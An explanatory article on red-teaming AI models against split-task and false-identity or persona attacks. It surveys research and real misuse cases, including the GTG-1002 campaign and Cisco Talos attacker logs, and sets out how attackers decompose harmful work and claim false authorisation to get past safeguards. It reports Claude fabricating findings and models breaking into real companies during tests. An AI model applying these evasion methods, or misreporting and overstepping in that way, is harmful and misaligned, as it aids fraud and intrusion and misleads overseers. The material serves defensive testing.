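# Red-teaming AI models with split tasks and assumed personas

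## What split tasks and assumed personas are

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and the companies that deploy them add further checks. A user can sometimes get past both without any technical trick. One way is to split the harmful task into parts that each look innocuous. Another is to change the context of the request, either by giving the model a character to play or by lying about who is asking and why. Both methods matter more now that many models run as agents, which work in a loop with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, and so can act as well as answer.

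A campaign is a harmful undertaking that needs many steps, often over several sessions. As a small example, a criminal might want to steal a payment from Tarnwick Tools, an invented company that buys steel from several suppliers and pays them by bank transfer. An old way to do this is to pose as a supplier, tell the accounts office that the supplier has changed banks, and collect the next transfer.

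In what testers call the monolithic task, a criminal describes the whole plan to an agent and asks it to do the work. Because the request states the criminal's aim, a model with ordinary safety training will probably decline.

Now suppose the criminal spreads the work over a week of separate conversations. He asks for an overview of the firms that supply Tarnwick, then a business letter about a change of bank details, then an invoice layout, and then a polite payment reminder. Each is a routine office request that doesn't mention fraud, and only the criminal knows how the results fit together.

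Alternatively, he again presents the whole plan openly, but adds that he works for a security firm Tarnwick has hired to test whether its accounts office would fall for a fake supplier. Companies do buy such tests. The model is asked to do the same work as in the monolithic task, but is also given a reason that would make the work legitimate if it were true.

### What a red team tests

Red teaming is adversarial testing, authorised by a system's owner, that looks for ways to make the system fail. The red team acts as the attacker and records which attacks got through, how far they got, and which defences they got past. The system under test usually includes more than the model. Commercial deployments tend to have four kinds of safeguards, which are measures against misuse.

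Developers use refusal training to make the model itself decline certain requests, based on the text in the current conversation. Classifiers are separate models that score text for harmful content. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it. A monitor is a second system that reads the traffic or the agent's actions and flags suspected misuse for a person to review or the software to block. Some monitors judge each message separately, while stateful monitors also consider evidence from earlier requests. Account-level checks apply to the customer rather than the text, using proof of identity, payment details, links between accounts, and suspension.

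The boundaries between the four kinds of safeguard are a matter of convention. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) distinguishes only two layers, the model's own safety training and an external monitor, and counts input and output filters as the simplest monitors. The finer division is more useful to a tester because each kind of safeguard has access to a different amount of the campaign. An input classifier may process only one letter about bank details, while a model trained to refuse harmful requests may have the whole conversation. The account team may be able to connect this week's conversations with a payment card from an earlier fraud. A finding that "the system failed" is incomplete unless it identifies which safeguards had the relevant information but missed it and which never had it.

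All of these safeguards also face a constraint that attackers do not. Pramod and colleagues point out that a deployer can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of legitimate traffic. A monitor that catches every fraud by flagging every letter is useless, so a monitor's catch rate means little without its false positive rate, the share of legitimate use it wrongly flags.

### Task decomposition

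The same paper, from the University of Oxford, gives a formal definition of a decomposition attack. Let H be the set of all harmful or disallowed intents, and let h be one of them, here the theft of Tarnwick's payment. The attacker turns h into a sequence of k subtasks, S = ⟨q₁, …, qₖ⟩, that meets two conditions:

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h

qᵢ ⊭ h, for every i from 1 to k

The sign ⊨ stands for "is enough to accomplish". Together the subtasks achieve the harmful intent, and none of them achieves it alone.

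The second condition excludes a subtask that would accomplish all of h, but it allows one that does some lesser harm, as in the paper's own worked example. An agent drafts an email meant to trick people out of their passwords at message 14 of the record and commits to sending it at message 25. It then harvests the passwords and logs in, but it doesn't commit to the final goal of mailing the stolen data to the attacker until message 67. If a model carries on through such a sequence, the tester learns more about its willingness to help with phishing than about its ability to spot a hidden purpose.

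Testing whether a model detects the hidden purpose also requires each subtask to look innocuous to a reader who sees nothing else. Red teams usually use "task decomposition" in this sense, and a subtask is one piece of the decomposed task, as the model receives it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful agent tasks, split into six subtasks on average. The paper tested whether the subtasks looked innocuous by showing each one, without the parent task or neighbouring subtasks, to three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. None of the three had been used to build the tasks. The paper also compared the guards' verdicts with human judgement on a random sample of 150 subtasks. Without such a check, testers can't tell whether a refusal means that the model recognised the plan or only that one subtask was badly disguised.

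*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes how an attacker can use split tasks in question answering. The attacker splits the task, puts each subtask to the target model, and uses the replies to work out a solution to the original task, often with help from a second model. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, meaning an input crafted to defeat a model's safeguards, because there is no refusal to overcome. With an agent, part of the assembly can happen outside any conversation, as when the letter is in one folder, the invoice is in another, and the mailbox is already set up.

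That account assumes that the attacker could not have done the task without the target model. Tarnwick's criminal may write good letters himself. In that case the model has completed every subtask but given him almost no help, so subtask completion and benefit to the attacker need to be measured separately.

### Why a judge of single requests misses it

A clerk at a real steel supplier that really has changed banks might ask for the same letter as the criminal, in the same words. A judge that reads only this request has no basis for treating the two differently. Allowing the letter lets the fraud go ahead, while blocking it means refusing the clerk's legitimate request, an error called over-refusal. Better training cannot remove this dilemma, because the text and facts that distinguish the clerk from the criminal never reach the judge.

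Blocking such letters is unattractive because so few of them serve a fraud. If the rate were one in 10,000 (an invented figure), a judge that blocked them all would turn away 9,999 honest users for each criminal it stopped. The combination of requests is much stronger evidence of fraud than any single request, since few honest people research a company's suppliers, write in the name of one of them, and then prepare a matching invoice.

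Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, call requests like the letter dual-intent. Their example is someone who wants to cheat elderly people and asks where to find older people and how to befriend them. They also tested 744 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters flag when a user asks them directly. A small attacking model broke each question into subquestions and put these to a larger model behind several filters. It extracted more information than an automated jailbreak method did and set off the filters less often. The models date from 2024 and current ones may well refuse more, but the reasoning does not depend on a weak model. A jailbreak has to produce a forbidden output, whereas a decomposition attack lets the attacker learn something forbidden from outputs that are each permissible, so a filter can work exactly as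 its designers intended and still miss it. Glukhov and colleagues also argue that any defence which limits this kind of leakage must make the model less useful to legitimate users, because they want the same information.

The judge therefore needs to see more. How much more depends on the attacker, who may use several accounts or providers. Even a judge that sees the entire sequence can still go wrong if part of what it reads is false.

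### Assigned persona and claimed identity

"Persona manipulation" is a loose term for two different things. An assigned persona is a character or role that the user asks the model to adopt, in an attempt to change how it behaves. A claimed identity is what the user says about who they are or what they are authorised to do, in an attempt to change how the model interprets the situation.

The wider literature also separates personas assigned to the model from the user's identity or the context of a request. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, distinguishes work that assigns personas to models from work that adapts models to the personas of their users. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, lists role play and "benign context framing" as separate techniques within one family. The latter places a malicious request in a scenario that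 seems to carry less risk. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) uses "role-play" more loosely, for operators who falsely claimed to work for security firms. A tester reproducing that tactic would claim a false identity rather than assign the model a persona.

Some evidence about assigned personas comes from a model's internal activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close they are to those of the model's default character, the helpful assistant. In one illustrative conversation, the researchers told Qwen, a model from Alibaba, to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading. The instruction moved the activations away from the assistant character. Questions about the broker's past kept them away, and ordinary practical questions brought them back. When the researchers limited how far the activations could move,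 Qwen still accepted the role but refused the requests or redirected them to ethical alternatives. So a model can play a part without doing what the part calls for. This single conversation illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

A claimed identity can work on a model without changing its character. If the claim is false, the model applies its usual rules, which permit commissioned security tests, to a situation that does not exist. If a model playing a swindler in a story writes the letter to Tarnwick, the letter will work on the accounts office as well as any other, so the story doesn't change whether the model should write it. But if the user really is the tester Tarnwick hired, the same letter is part of an honest job. Before scoring help under a claimed identity as a failure, a red team therefore has to decide what evidence the model should have had.

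In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user told five assistants that he was one of their developers, and none accepted the claim alone. Abbas and Xu argue that proof of identity has to come from a component outside the conversation, such as an authenticated session or a signed credential, which makes it an account-level check. They also separate identity from authorisation. Two of the models, Qwen and Mistral, later called the user "verified" based on a quiz they had written and marked themselves, but when asked, both said this gave him no new access. Those answers don't show what the models would actually do, but a system can still misidentify a user and correctly limit what that user can access.

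A model may not accept the persona a user claims. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 13B, a small model that is now several generations old, by putting declarations of good character before harmful queries. Only one of the four virtuous personas tried, "curious", clearly made the model more willing to answer. The researchers then altered the model's activations directly to change how it represented the user. In the strongest case, steering the model away from treating the user as selfish raised the share of harmful queries it answered from 39% to 52%. Some of these changes led the model to interpret dangerous queries more charitably. A person typing into a chat window cannot edit activations, so the result does not measure how effective a lie would be, but it does suggest why a lie would work when the model accepts it.

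### Why testers treat them together

A model has to infer harm from context, such as who is asking, why, and what came before. Splitting a task into smaller requests removes that context. A user who claims a false identity replaces it with false context, and a user who assigns the model a persona adds a fictional one. In each case, the model may be able to recognise the harm but lack the information it needs, or have misleading information instead.

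Each method also makes the other more convincing. A stranger's request for a letter in a supplier's name is slightly odd, but a claim to work in that supplier's office removes the oddity. A claim that would invite doubt if it had to justify an entire fraud seems hardly worth questioning when it accompanies one invoice. The operators in Anthropic's account used false identities and split tasks in the same campaign. The combination complicates defence because a fix for one method may not help with the other. A stateful monitor can reassemble the pieces of the Tarnwick fraud, but the result matches exactly the security test that the user said he was running. An account check can confirm that he works for a security firm, but not that Tarnwick hired it. A programme that tests splitting and personas only separately will miss both failures.

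Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the agent reads a harmful instruction in its environment, such as in an email or a web page, and follows it as though the user had sent it. In decomposition and persona attacks, the attacker is the user, whose instructions the agent is supposed to obey.

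## What recorded misuse tells a tester to look for

A red team cannot try every way of splitting a task or lying to a model, so it can use a threat model to choose which to try. A threat model is a written description of the attackers a system should withstand: what they want, what access and skills they have, how they present their requests, and what would stop them. A team can invent such an attacker, like the criminal in the Tarnwick example, but it will tend to invent one whose methods it already expects, which it can check against records of real misuse.

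For each incident, the tester works out what the attacker asked the model to do, what information was available to the model at that moment, what people did between requests, and what ended the operation. The tester then designs tests that reproduce those conditions.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

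The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. After an operator entered a target, the framework had Claude survey the target's systems, find weaknesses, write code to exploit them, collect passwords and sort stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations per second. People made the most important decisions, such as whether to move from surveying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

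To get Claude to cooperate, the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive testing. The framework also divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude.

The false claim of authorisation and the splitting may have solved different problems. According to Anthropic, the framework used Claude both to divide the attacks into tasks and to carry the tasks out. An instance planning an attack has far more information about it than one checking a single password, so splitting alone would not have hidden the purpose from the planner. The false claim could have made the plan look acceptable. Anthropic's account does not make this distinction, but the possibility is reason enough to test a model both as a planner that receives the whole job with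 a false justification and as a worker that receives one piece.

The campaign also spanned multiple conversations. The framework tracked each attack's progress and combined results from several sessions, while Claude kept detailed notes in files. Operators could resume after an interruption or hand the work to a colleague. A test limited to one conversation doesn't cover any of this.

Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection, which is an argument for stateful monitors. It does not say which signal triggered detection or how many requests had already gone through. A tester should record how far the attacker got before the alarm, because an alarm that sounds only after the attacker has copied a database is too late to prevent the theft.

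Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Red teams also can't treat an agent's claim that it broke into a server as evidence that it did, so they need a test environment whose state they can inspect themselves.

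### Criticism of the GTG-1002 account

Almost everything known publicly about the campaign comes from Anthropic, the company whose model the attackers used. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's computers, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that defenders without these indicators cannot determine whether the same group also attacked them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others.

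The missing indicators matter less to a red team than to a defender. A tester can design a realistic campaign without knowing which servers the attackers rented, though publishing the indicators would have let outsiders check more of the story. A more relevant objection came from Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often people had to intervene, where the model went wrong, or which tasks it had actually sped up. Anthropic also didn't publish how many requests Claude refused. The case therefore supports a test's general design but gives testers no rate to compare their results with.

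The 80 to 90 percent figure describes the tactical work, which could not start until skilled people had built the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that without the framework, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. A red team that gives one tester an afternoon and a chat window is therefore simulating a much weaker attacker than GTG-1002. If the model passes, the result applies only to that weaker attacker.

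MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has a structured entry on the case. The entry lists more than 20 techniques, from scanning for vulnerabilities to creating a hidden account, and links each to what the group did with Claude. A tester can use the list to choose realistic subtasks. But the list doesn't include task splitting or false identities, which MITRE mentions only in its summary of the campaign. A team that builds its tests from the list alone would therefore reproduce the intrusion but leave out how the attackers got the model to help.

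### Logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of prompt logs collected from attackers who had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These logs, which AI tools leave on a user's machine, can preserve an attacker's arguments with a model, including the model's refusals.

Talos found attackers using simple methods rather than sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Many claimed to own the equipment they wanted to attack, and the model often accepted this without verification. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems set up for the purpose. Some divided risky work across sessions and files. In one framework, Hephaestus, more than a dozen agents had narrow roles and none was given the full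 objective. Talos found little or no sign that a model had resisted, and the operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

Other cases are useful because the model did object. A bulk-mail operator wanted to send supposed account updates to addresses from several sources. The model pointed out that the recipients had no account with him and called the plan close to phishing. He replied that they came from his own former user base. Cisco Talos reports that the model then reversed its assessment and supplied an innocent explanation for the evidence against him, which he had not offered. A test that puts the false claim in the opening message would miss this, so testers can also make the claim after a refusal, when the conversation already contains facts that contradict it, and see whether the model takes those facts into account.

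In another log, a man who said he was testing his home network's protection asked for a tool that floods a target with traffic. The model later expressed suspicion and repeatedly pushed back, but it had already delivered the basic tool. Testers will find that the safeguard acted too late if they record what the attacker has at each point, rather than scoring only the last reply, which they would record as a refusal.

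The same user could also get different answers in different conversations. A Portuguese-speaking operator asked for an attack on a live website, and the model required written authorisation. In other conversations, he briefly stated that he owned the site or server, and active attacks on it followed. The tasks also differed, so these cases don't isolate the effect of claiming ownership, but they show that one refusal is weak evidence of how a model will treat the next request.

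One fraud operator saved his claim of authorisation in the assistant's memory, so it applied to every later session without him having to argue for it again. Many test set-ups clear the memory before each trial, which is good experimental practice but prevents testers from trying this method.

The logs also show a Spanish-speaking operator giving an agent the persona of a malicious hacker, with its own name, memory and standing instructions. Despite the persona, the first model he used refused when he looked for weaknesses in a Telegram app, so he moved to an uncensored model, which did the work. A tester who wants to know how much such a refusal hinders an attacker has to compare the result with what the attacker could get elsewhere.

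Some of the people in the logs may have been doing honest work. One workspace listed a bounty programme's permitted targets, exclusions and payments, and Cisco Talos judged the work apparently legitimate. Another user described his work as a capture-the-flag contest while trying to view live surveillance cameras without an account. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether some other users' work was legitimate. A red team should therefore include real security work among its tests and check whether the model treats it differently from misuse presented as security work.

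The study cannot establish a success rate because the attackers had exposed the material online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The sample leaves out attackers who protected their files, and it may well miss people who gave up after a refusal, before producing anything that researchers would notice. Talos's statement that most of the actors persuaded the models applies only to this group. The lack of elaborate tricks may also result from how the sample was formed, since people who are careless with their logs may be less inclined to use complicated methods. The logs are good evidence that a test programme must include simple claims and simple splitting, but they don't justify leaving out harder methods.

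### What has spread since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators found that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker they examined, including criminals and lone activists. Public software now provides much of the framework that GTG-1002 had to build. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. He used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, so his requests were mixed with legitimate customers' traffic. A threat model therefore needs to cover automated campaigns by attackers other than governments, and attackers who have no suspicious account of their own.

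The operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which an outsider trains another model on Claude's answers. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, it chose these cases because they were notable, and Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are not available to the general public. A red team therefore has to test directly whether the same methods would work on the stronger models.

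Several of the cases involve split work. An Iranian actor whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006 used free accounts to build surveillance software and fake login pages, partly by dividing projects into web development tasks that looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the actor split the work across smaller sessions. This is the closest these incident records come to comparing whole tasks with split ones. However, Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, and the two sets of requests may have differed in other ways. A controlled test would use the same harmful tasks in both forms.

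A group in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets. Its members spread the work over sessions so that no single session revealed their intent, and the safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. They also test-fired a rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude to help find out why. Real attackers learn from what happens outside the conversation, so a simulated attacker should be able to return with an error message or a failed result.

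In the GTG-27006 case, a Russian procurement manager looked for foreign suppliers of goods with military uses. Anthropic notes that his quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane. But he also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described how to get around European trade controls. A filter checking only a price request would not have seen those briefings. Testers should run some campaigns in which every subtask looks innocuous and others in which one request reveals the purpose, because that request can make the surrounding ones easier to interpret.

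False claims and persistence after a refusal appear throughout the same collection. GTG-17001 posed as a US defence manufacturer while drafting plans for a Chinese anti-torpedo system. GTG-84005 sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia but described it as a defence against disinformation. When Claude refused one of its requests, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. In GTG-14021, Claude refused to write a report for a Chinese security body but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. A test that ended at the first refusal would have counted GTG-14021 as a success for the model.

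The roles attackers assigned to Claude were often mundane. Operators in GTG-14021 and GTG-14022 told it to act as an analyst serving the Chinese state, and it wrote briefings about dissidents. A dating-app company, GTG-15001, ran more than 4,700 invented personas that talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, although its advertising promised real human matches. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Red teams that concentrate on theatrical villains would miss these roles. Not every role is an attempt to get around a safeguard, since GTG-17001 had Claude play a hostile reviewer just to improve its drafts.

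Anthropic cautions against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a person directed every step. A programme therefore needs tests with a human attacker as well as automated ones.

### Ordinary questions before an attack

All of these operations used a model for sustained work, but an attacker may need only a few answers. On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT a series of questions. According to Fortune (2025), he looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Someone buying fireworks for a holiday might also ask that last question. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT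 to plan attack* (2025) mentions more pointed questions about what would set off certain explosives.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that he divided his plan to deceive the model. People normally look things up one at a time, so a plan can arrive in pieces without any intent to deceive. Splitting a plan has the same effect on a judge that assesses each request separately, whether or not the split is deliberate, so a threat model should include attackers who have never thought about safeguards.

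The sheriff said there was "clear evidence" that the soldier had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. That doesn't establish how much the answers helped, or whether he could have found them just as easily with a search engine. The experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role in the planning should raise concern.

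### From incidents to test properties

How often a pattern appears in these records is a poor guide to its importance, because it depends on what investigators could find. Whether it appears in different kinds of source is a better guide. Task splitting and unverified claims appear both in a provider's investigations and in files from attackers' own machines, so any programme should test for both. Patterns that rest on one case, such as the claim stored in memory, are also worth testing because they are easy to try and would affect every later session.

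For an office agent like the one in the Tarnwick example, the resulting threat model might describe a fraudster with ordinary technical skills and several accounts. He says the company has hired him to test the agent, keeps the results of each session in his own files, and checks them before going on. When the model refuses, he rewords the request or takes that piece of the task to another provider. The table lists what a test must include for each part of such a description.

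| Observed pattern | Where it appeared | Property the test must have |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers spread work over several sessions | GTG-1002, GTG-30006, GTG-87001 | Several separate sessions, with results that the attacker carries from one to the next |
| The model acts through tools | GTG-1002, Hephaestus | Working tools in a contained environment |
| The model reports successes that did not happen | GTG-1002 | Scoring based on the state of the environment |
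| Attackers claim a job, ownership or permission that nobody verifies | GTG-1002, GTG-17001, logs studied by Cisco Talos | The same task with no claim, a false claim and a true one |
| A person steers between steps and persists after a refusal | GTG-1002, GTG-84005, GTG-14021 | An attacker who can review results, reword requests and try again |
| The model objects after it has already helped | The traffic-flooding tool | A record of what the attacker holds at each refusal |
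| A claim of authorisation persists in memory | The fraud operator's logs | Memory and instruction files that survive between sessions |
| Attackers assign the model an ordinary job | GTG-14021, GTG-14022, GTG-15001 | Everyday professional roles as well as fictional characters |
| Attackers move to a model that refuses less | The Telegram case | A comparison with what a model without refusals provides |
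| Honest and dishonest work look alike | Bug-bounty and security-testing logs | Matching legitimate tasks, to measure over-refusal |
| Detection comes only after sustained activity | GTG-1002 | The full sequence of traffic, and a record of how far the campaign had gone at the first alarm |
| A user asks separate questions and acts alone | The Las Vegas attack | Question-and-answer tests without an agent |

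## Setting up the programme: people, access, scope and containment

No single test can have every property in that table, so a red team has to decide what it wants to learn before building anything.

### Choosing the question

Some teams want to know whether the model refuses. For the Tarnwick fraud, they would give the model the whole plan, the same plan in pieces, and the plan with a false claim that Tarnwick had commissioned it, then count the refusals. They would switch off the classifiers and account checks, which might stop a request before the model could decline it. The result would show whether refusal training works on these requests, but not whether a criminal could steal the payment, because a monitor might catch him or the model might agree to help but do the work badly.

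To find out whether the deployed system stops the campaign, a team needs the product as customers receive it, with every safeguard running, and enough sessions and accounts to imitate a real attacker. The team then judges the system by how far the campaign gets. Even if the model writes every letter and invoice requested, the system succeeds if a monitor connects them in time for someone to block the account before the false bank details go out.

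To learn whether an attacker gains anything from the model, a team has to compare his results with what he could have done using a weaker model that refuses nothing. Testers call the difference misuse uplift.

The question a team chooses also affects how dangerous the test is. A team counting refusals can often use simulated tools, but a team measuring what an attacker could achieve may need working tools and a model without safeguards.

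### Who should test

The developer's own staff can test earliest and most often. They have the unreleased model and the logs, and they can fix what they find. But they tend to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests of the models' hacking skills, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. Its staff had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

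Government institutes bring specialist knowledge from outside the company. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), a CAISI team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, in certain circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijack of the agent, so finding it took expertise in both software security and agent hijacking. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

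UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws it found let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. These were in the product's configuration, so testing the model alone would not have revealed them.

US CAISI and UK AISI tested the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a weakness, since patched, that let testers get material past an early version by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it. Unverified claims can therefore work on a classifier as well as on a model. Other attacks split harmful text, rather than a task, into harmless-looking fragments.

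Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose products the institutes tested, and neither company gives a success rate for the attacks on its classifiers or biological safeguards. The testing is also voluntary, so it depends on what access a developer grants. Raconteur reports that critics, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also fault the British and American institutes for not using standard methods, so two institutes' results may differ because their tests differ.

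Contractors can build environments that a developer lacks, but the work then involves a handover, where each side may misunderstand what the other has set up. Using contractors also gives more people access to powerful models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that an unauthorised group had reached Claude Mythos Preview with the help of the credentials of someone who worked for an evaluation contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment.

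Open competitions and bug bounties attract many people with different ideas. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, credits a competition that UK AISI ran with the security firm Gray Swan with identifying 62,000 vulnerabilities in agents, but he doesn't say how many had the same cause. Anthropic found that public bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that need deep technical knowledge. A participant who can earn a prize for one forbidden reply also has little reason to spend a week on a campaign in which every reply looks innocent.

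The team running the tests will need domain experts. A fraud investigator can tell whether the invoice for Tarnwick would fool an accounts office, and an accounts clerk can tell whether a subtask resembles normal work. Without them, the team may count useless outputs as successes or write subtasks that no honest customer would send.

Automated attackers can try thousands of variations and repeat them after every change to the system. The government testers at Anthropic built software that improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one, which works across a whole class of harmful requests. However, such software optimises for its scoring rule, so if the rule counts only single unsafe replies, the software earns no reward for finding a harmful plan spread across individually harmless replies.

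### The joint testing exercise

Institutes have also run tests together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in learning how to test agents than in the models' scores.

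In the fraud and leakage strand, they tested two agents in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were honest tasks in which the agent would encounter a planted malicious instruction or could carelessly leak information. Two more models judged the complete record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and human annotators checked the verdicts.

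Few public tests for agents existed, so the participants adapted questions written for chatbots, changing requests for instructions into requests for action. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks. All the tools were synthetic, meaning they imitated an action, such as sending money, without performing it. Some of the original datasets had used a language model to generate the tools' replies, but the replies changed from one run to the next, so the participants wrote the tools by hand. A team comparing whole and split tasks also needs consistent replies, because otherwise it can't tell whether splitting the task or a different reply from a tool changed the agent's behaviour.

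The scoring rules suit open requests better than split ones. On a malicious task, an agent passed only if it refused outright, and partial completion counted as a failure. On an honest task, outright refusal counted as a failure. If a team applied these rules to each piece of a well-split fraud, the agent could pass on every piece and still complete the fraud, because each piece looks like an honest task, so the team also has to score the outcome of all the pieces together.

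Annotators in the exercise also recorded whether an agent's reasoning, actions and final answer agreed. This check carries over directly, and it exposes an agent that announces a refusal after doing the harmful work.

### PersonaTeaming

Human testers reuse familiar tricks, and automated attackers usually work through categories that their designers fixed in advance. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) try to widen the range of attacks by having the tester, human or automated, adopt a persona. This is a third sense of "persona", besides the assigned persona and the claimed identity. The tester uses the persona to think of attacks, and the model under test may never be told about it.

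The automated version starts with a harmful request from an existing test set. A language model then rewrites the request as a given persona might put it, working out a tone, a motive and a pretext from the persona's description. Some personas are experts in attack, such as a political strategist, and others are ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The software can also invent a new persona, score it and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well each suits the request, and keep the new one if its score is at least as high.

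Deng and colleagues tried this on six GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. Their method had a higher attack success rate than RainbowPlus, the automated method they built it on, and kept the requests varied, though the gain depended on the type of persona and how they used it. They counted any unsafe reply as a success, which is much easier to achieve than completing a harmful campaign. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both rewrote the requests and acted as judge, and the newest targets were from the Gemini 2.5 family, so the size of the gain may differ on current models.

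They also gave 11 practitioners an interface for writing their own personas. The practitioners were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote as "I" than when they described someone else. The software's suggestions gave them new ideas even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. To test the Tarnwick fraud, a team might try the personas of a new accounts clerk, a debt collector and a bored teenager. Each would ask for the letter differently. But the method varies single requests rather than plans, so the team would still have to work out how each persona might spread a fraud over a week.

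### What access the testers get

Once a team knows who will attack the model, it has to decide what the attackers may see and which safeguards they will face. These choices affect how to interpret the results.

| Condition of the test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only refusal training is active | The model helps, but another safeguard might have stopped the attack | The model itself resists this attack |
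| Every safeguard is active | The product lets this campaign through | Something stopped it, and the logs must show what |
| Testers can see classifier scores and internal policies | A flaw exists, though an outsider might take longer to find it | This is good evidence against attackers who know less |
| Account bans are off | The other safeguards have a gap, but a ban might have interrupted the attack | The other safeguards were enough |
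| The attacker has one account | The campaign doesn't depend on switching accounts | An attacker with several accounts might still succeed |
| Testers have a few hours | The flaw is easy for people with their skills to find | A patient attacker might still succeed |

"Safeguards off" can mean several things. In the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026, Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring but left the models' safety training in place. A helpful-only model, which developers make for testing, also lacks the refusals. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models and turned off individual safeguards so that the testers could examine each one separately. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so the institutes could develop an attack on a weak version and then adapt it to stronger ones.

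Both companies shared information that an ordinary attacker would not have. Anthropic's testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and OpenAI's could read the reasoning of its internal monitors. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its evaluations benefited from this access. A tester with the scores can see how close a failed attack came, while an outsider may learn only that it failed. The access makes testing faster, but the results then give little indication of how long an outsider would need.

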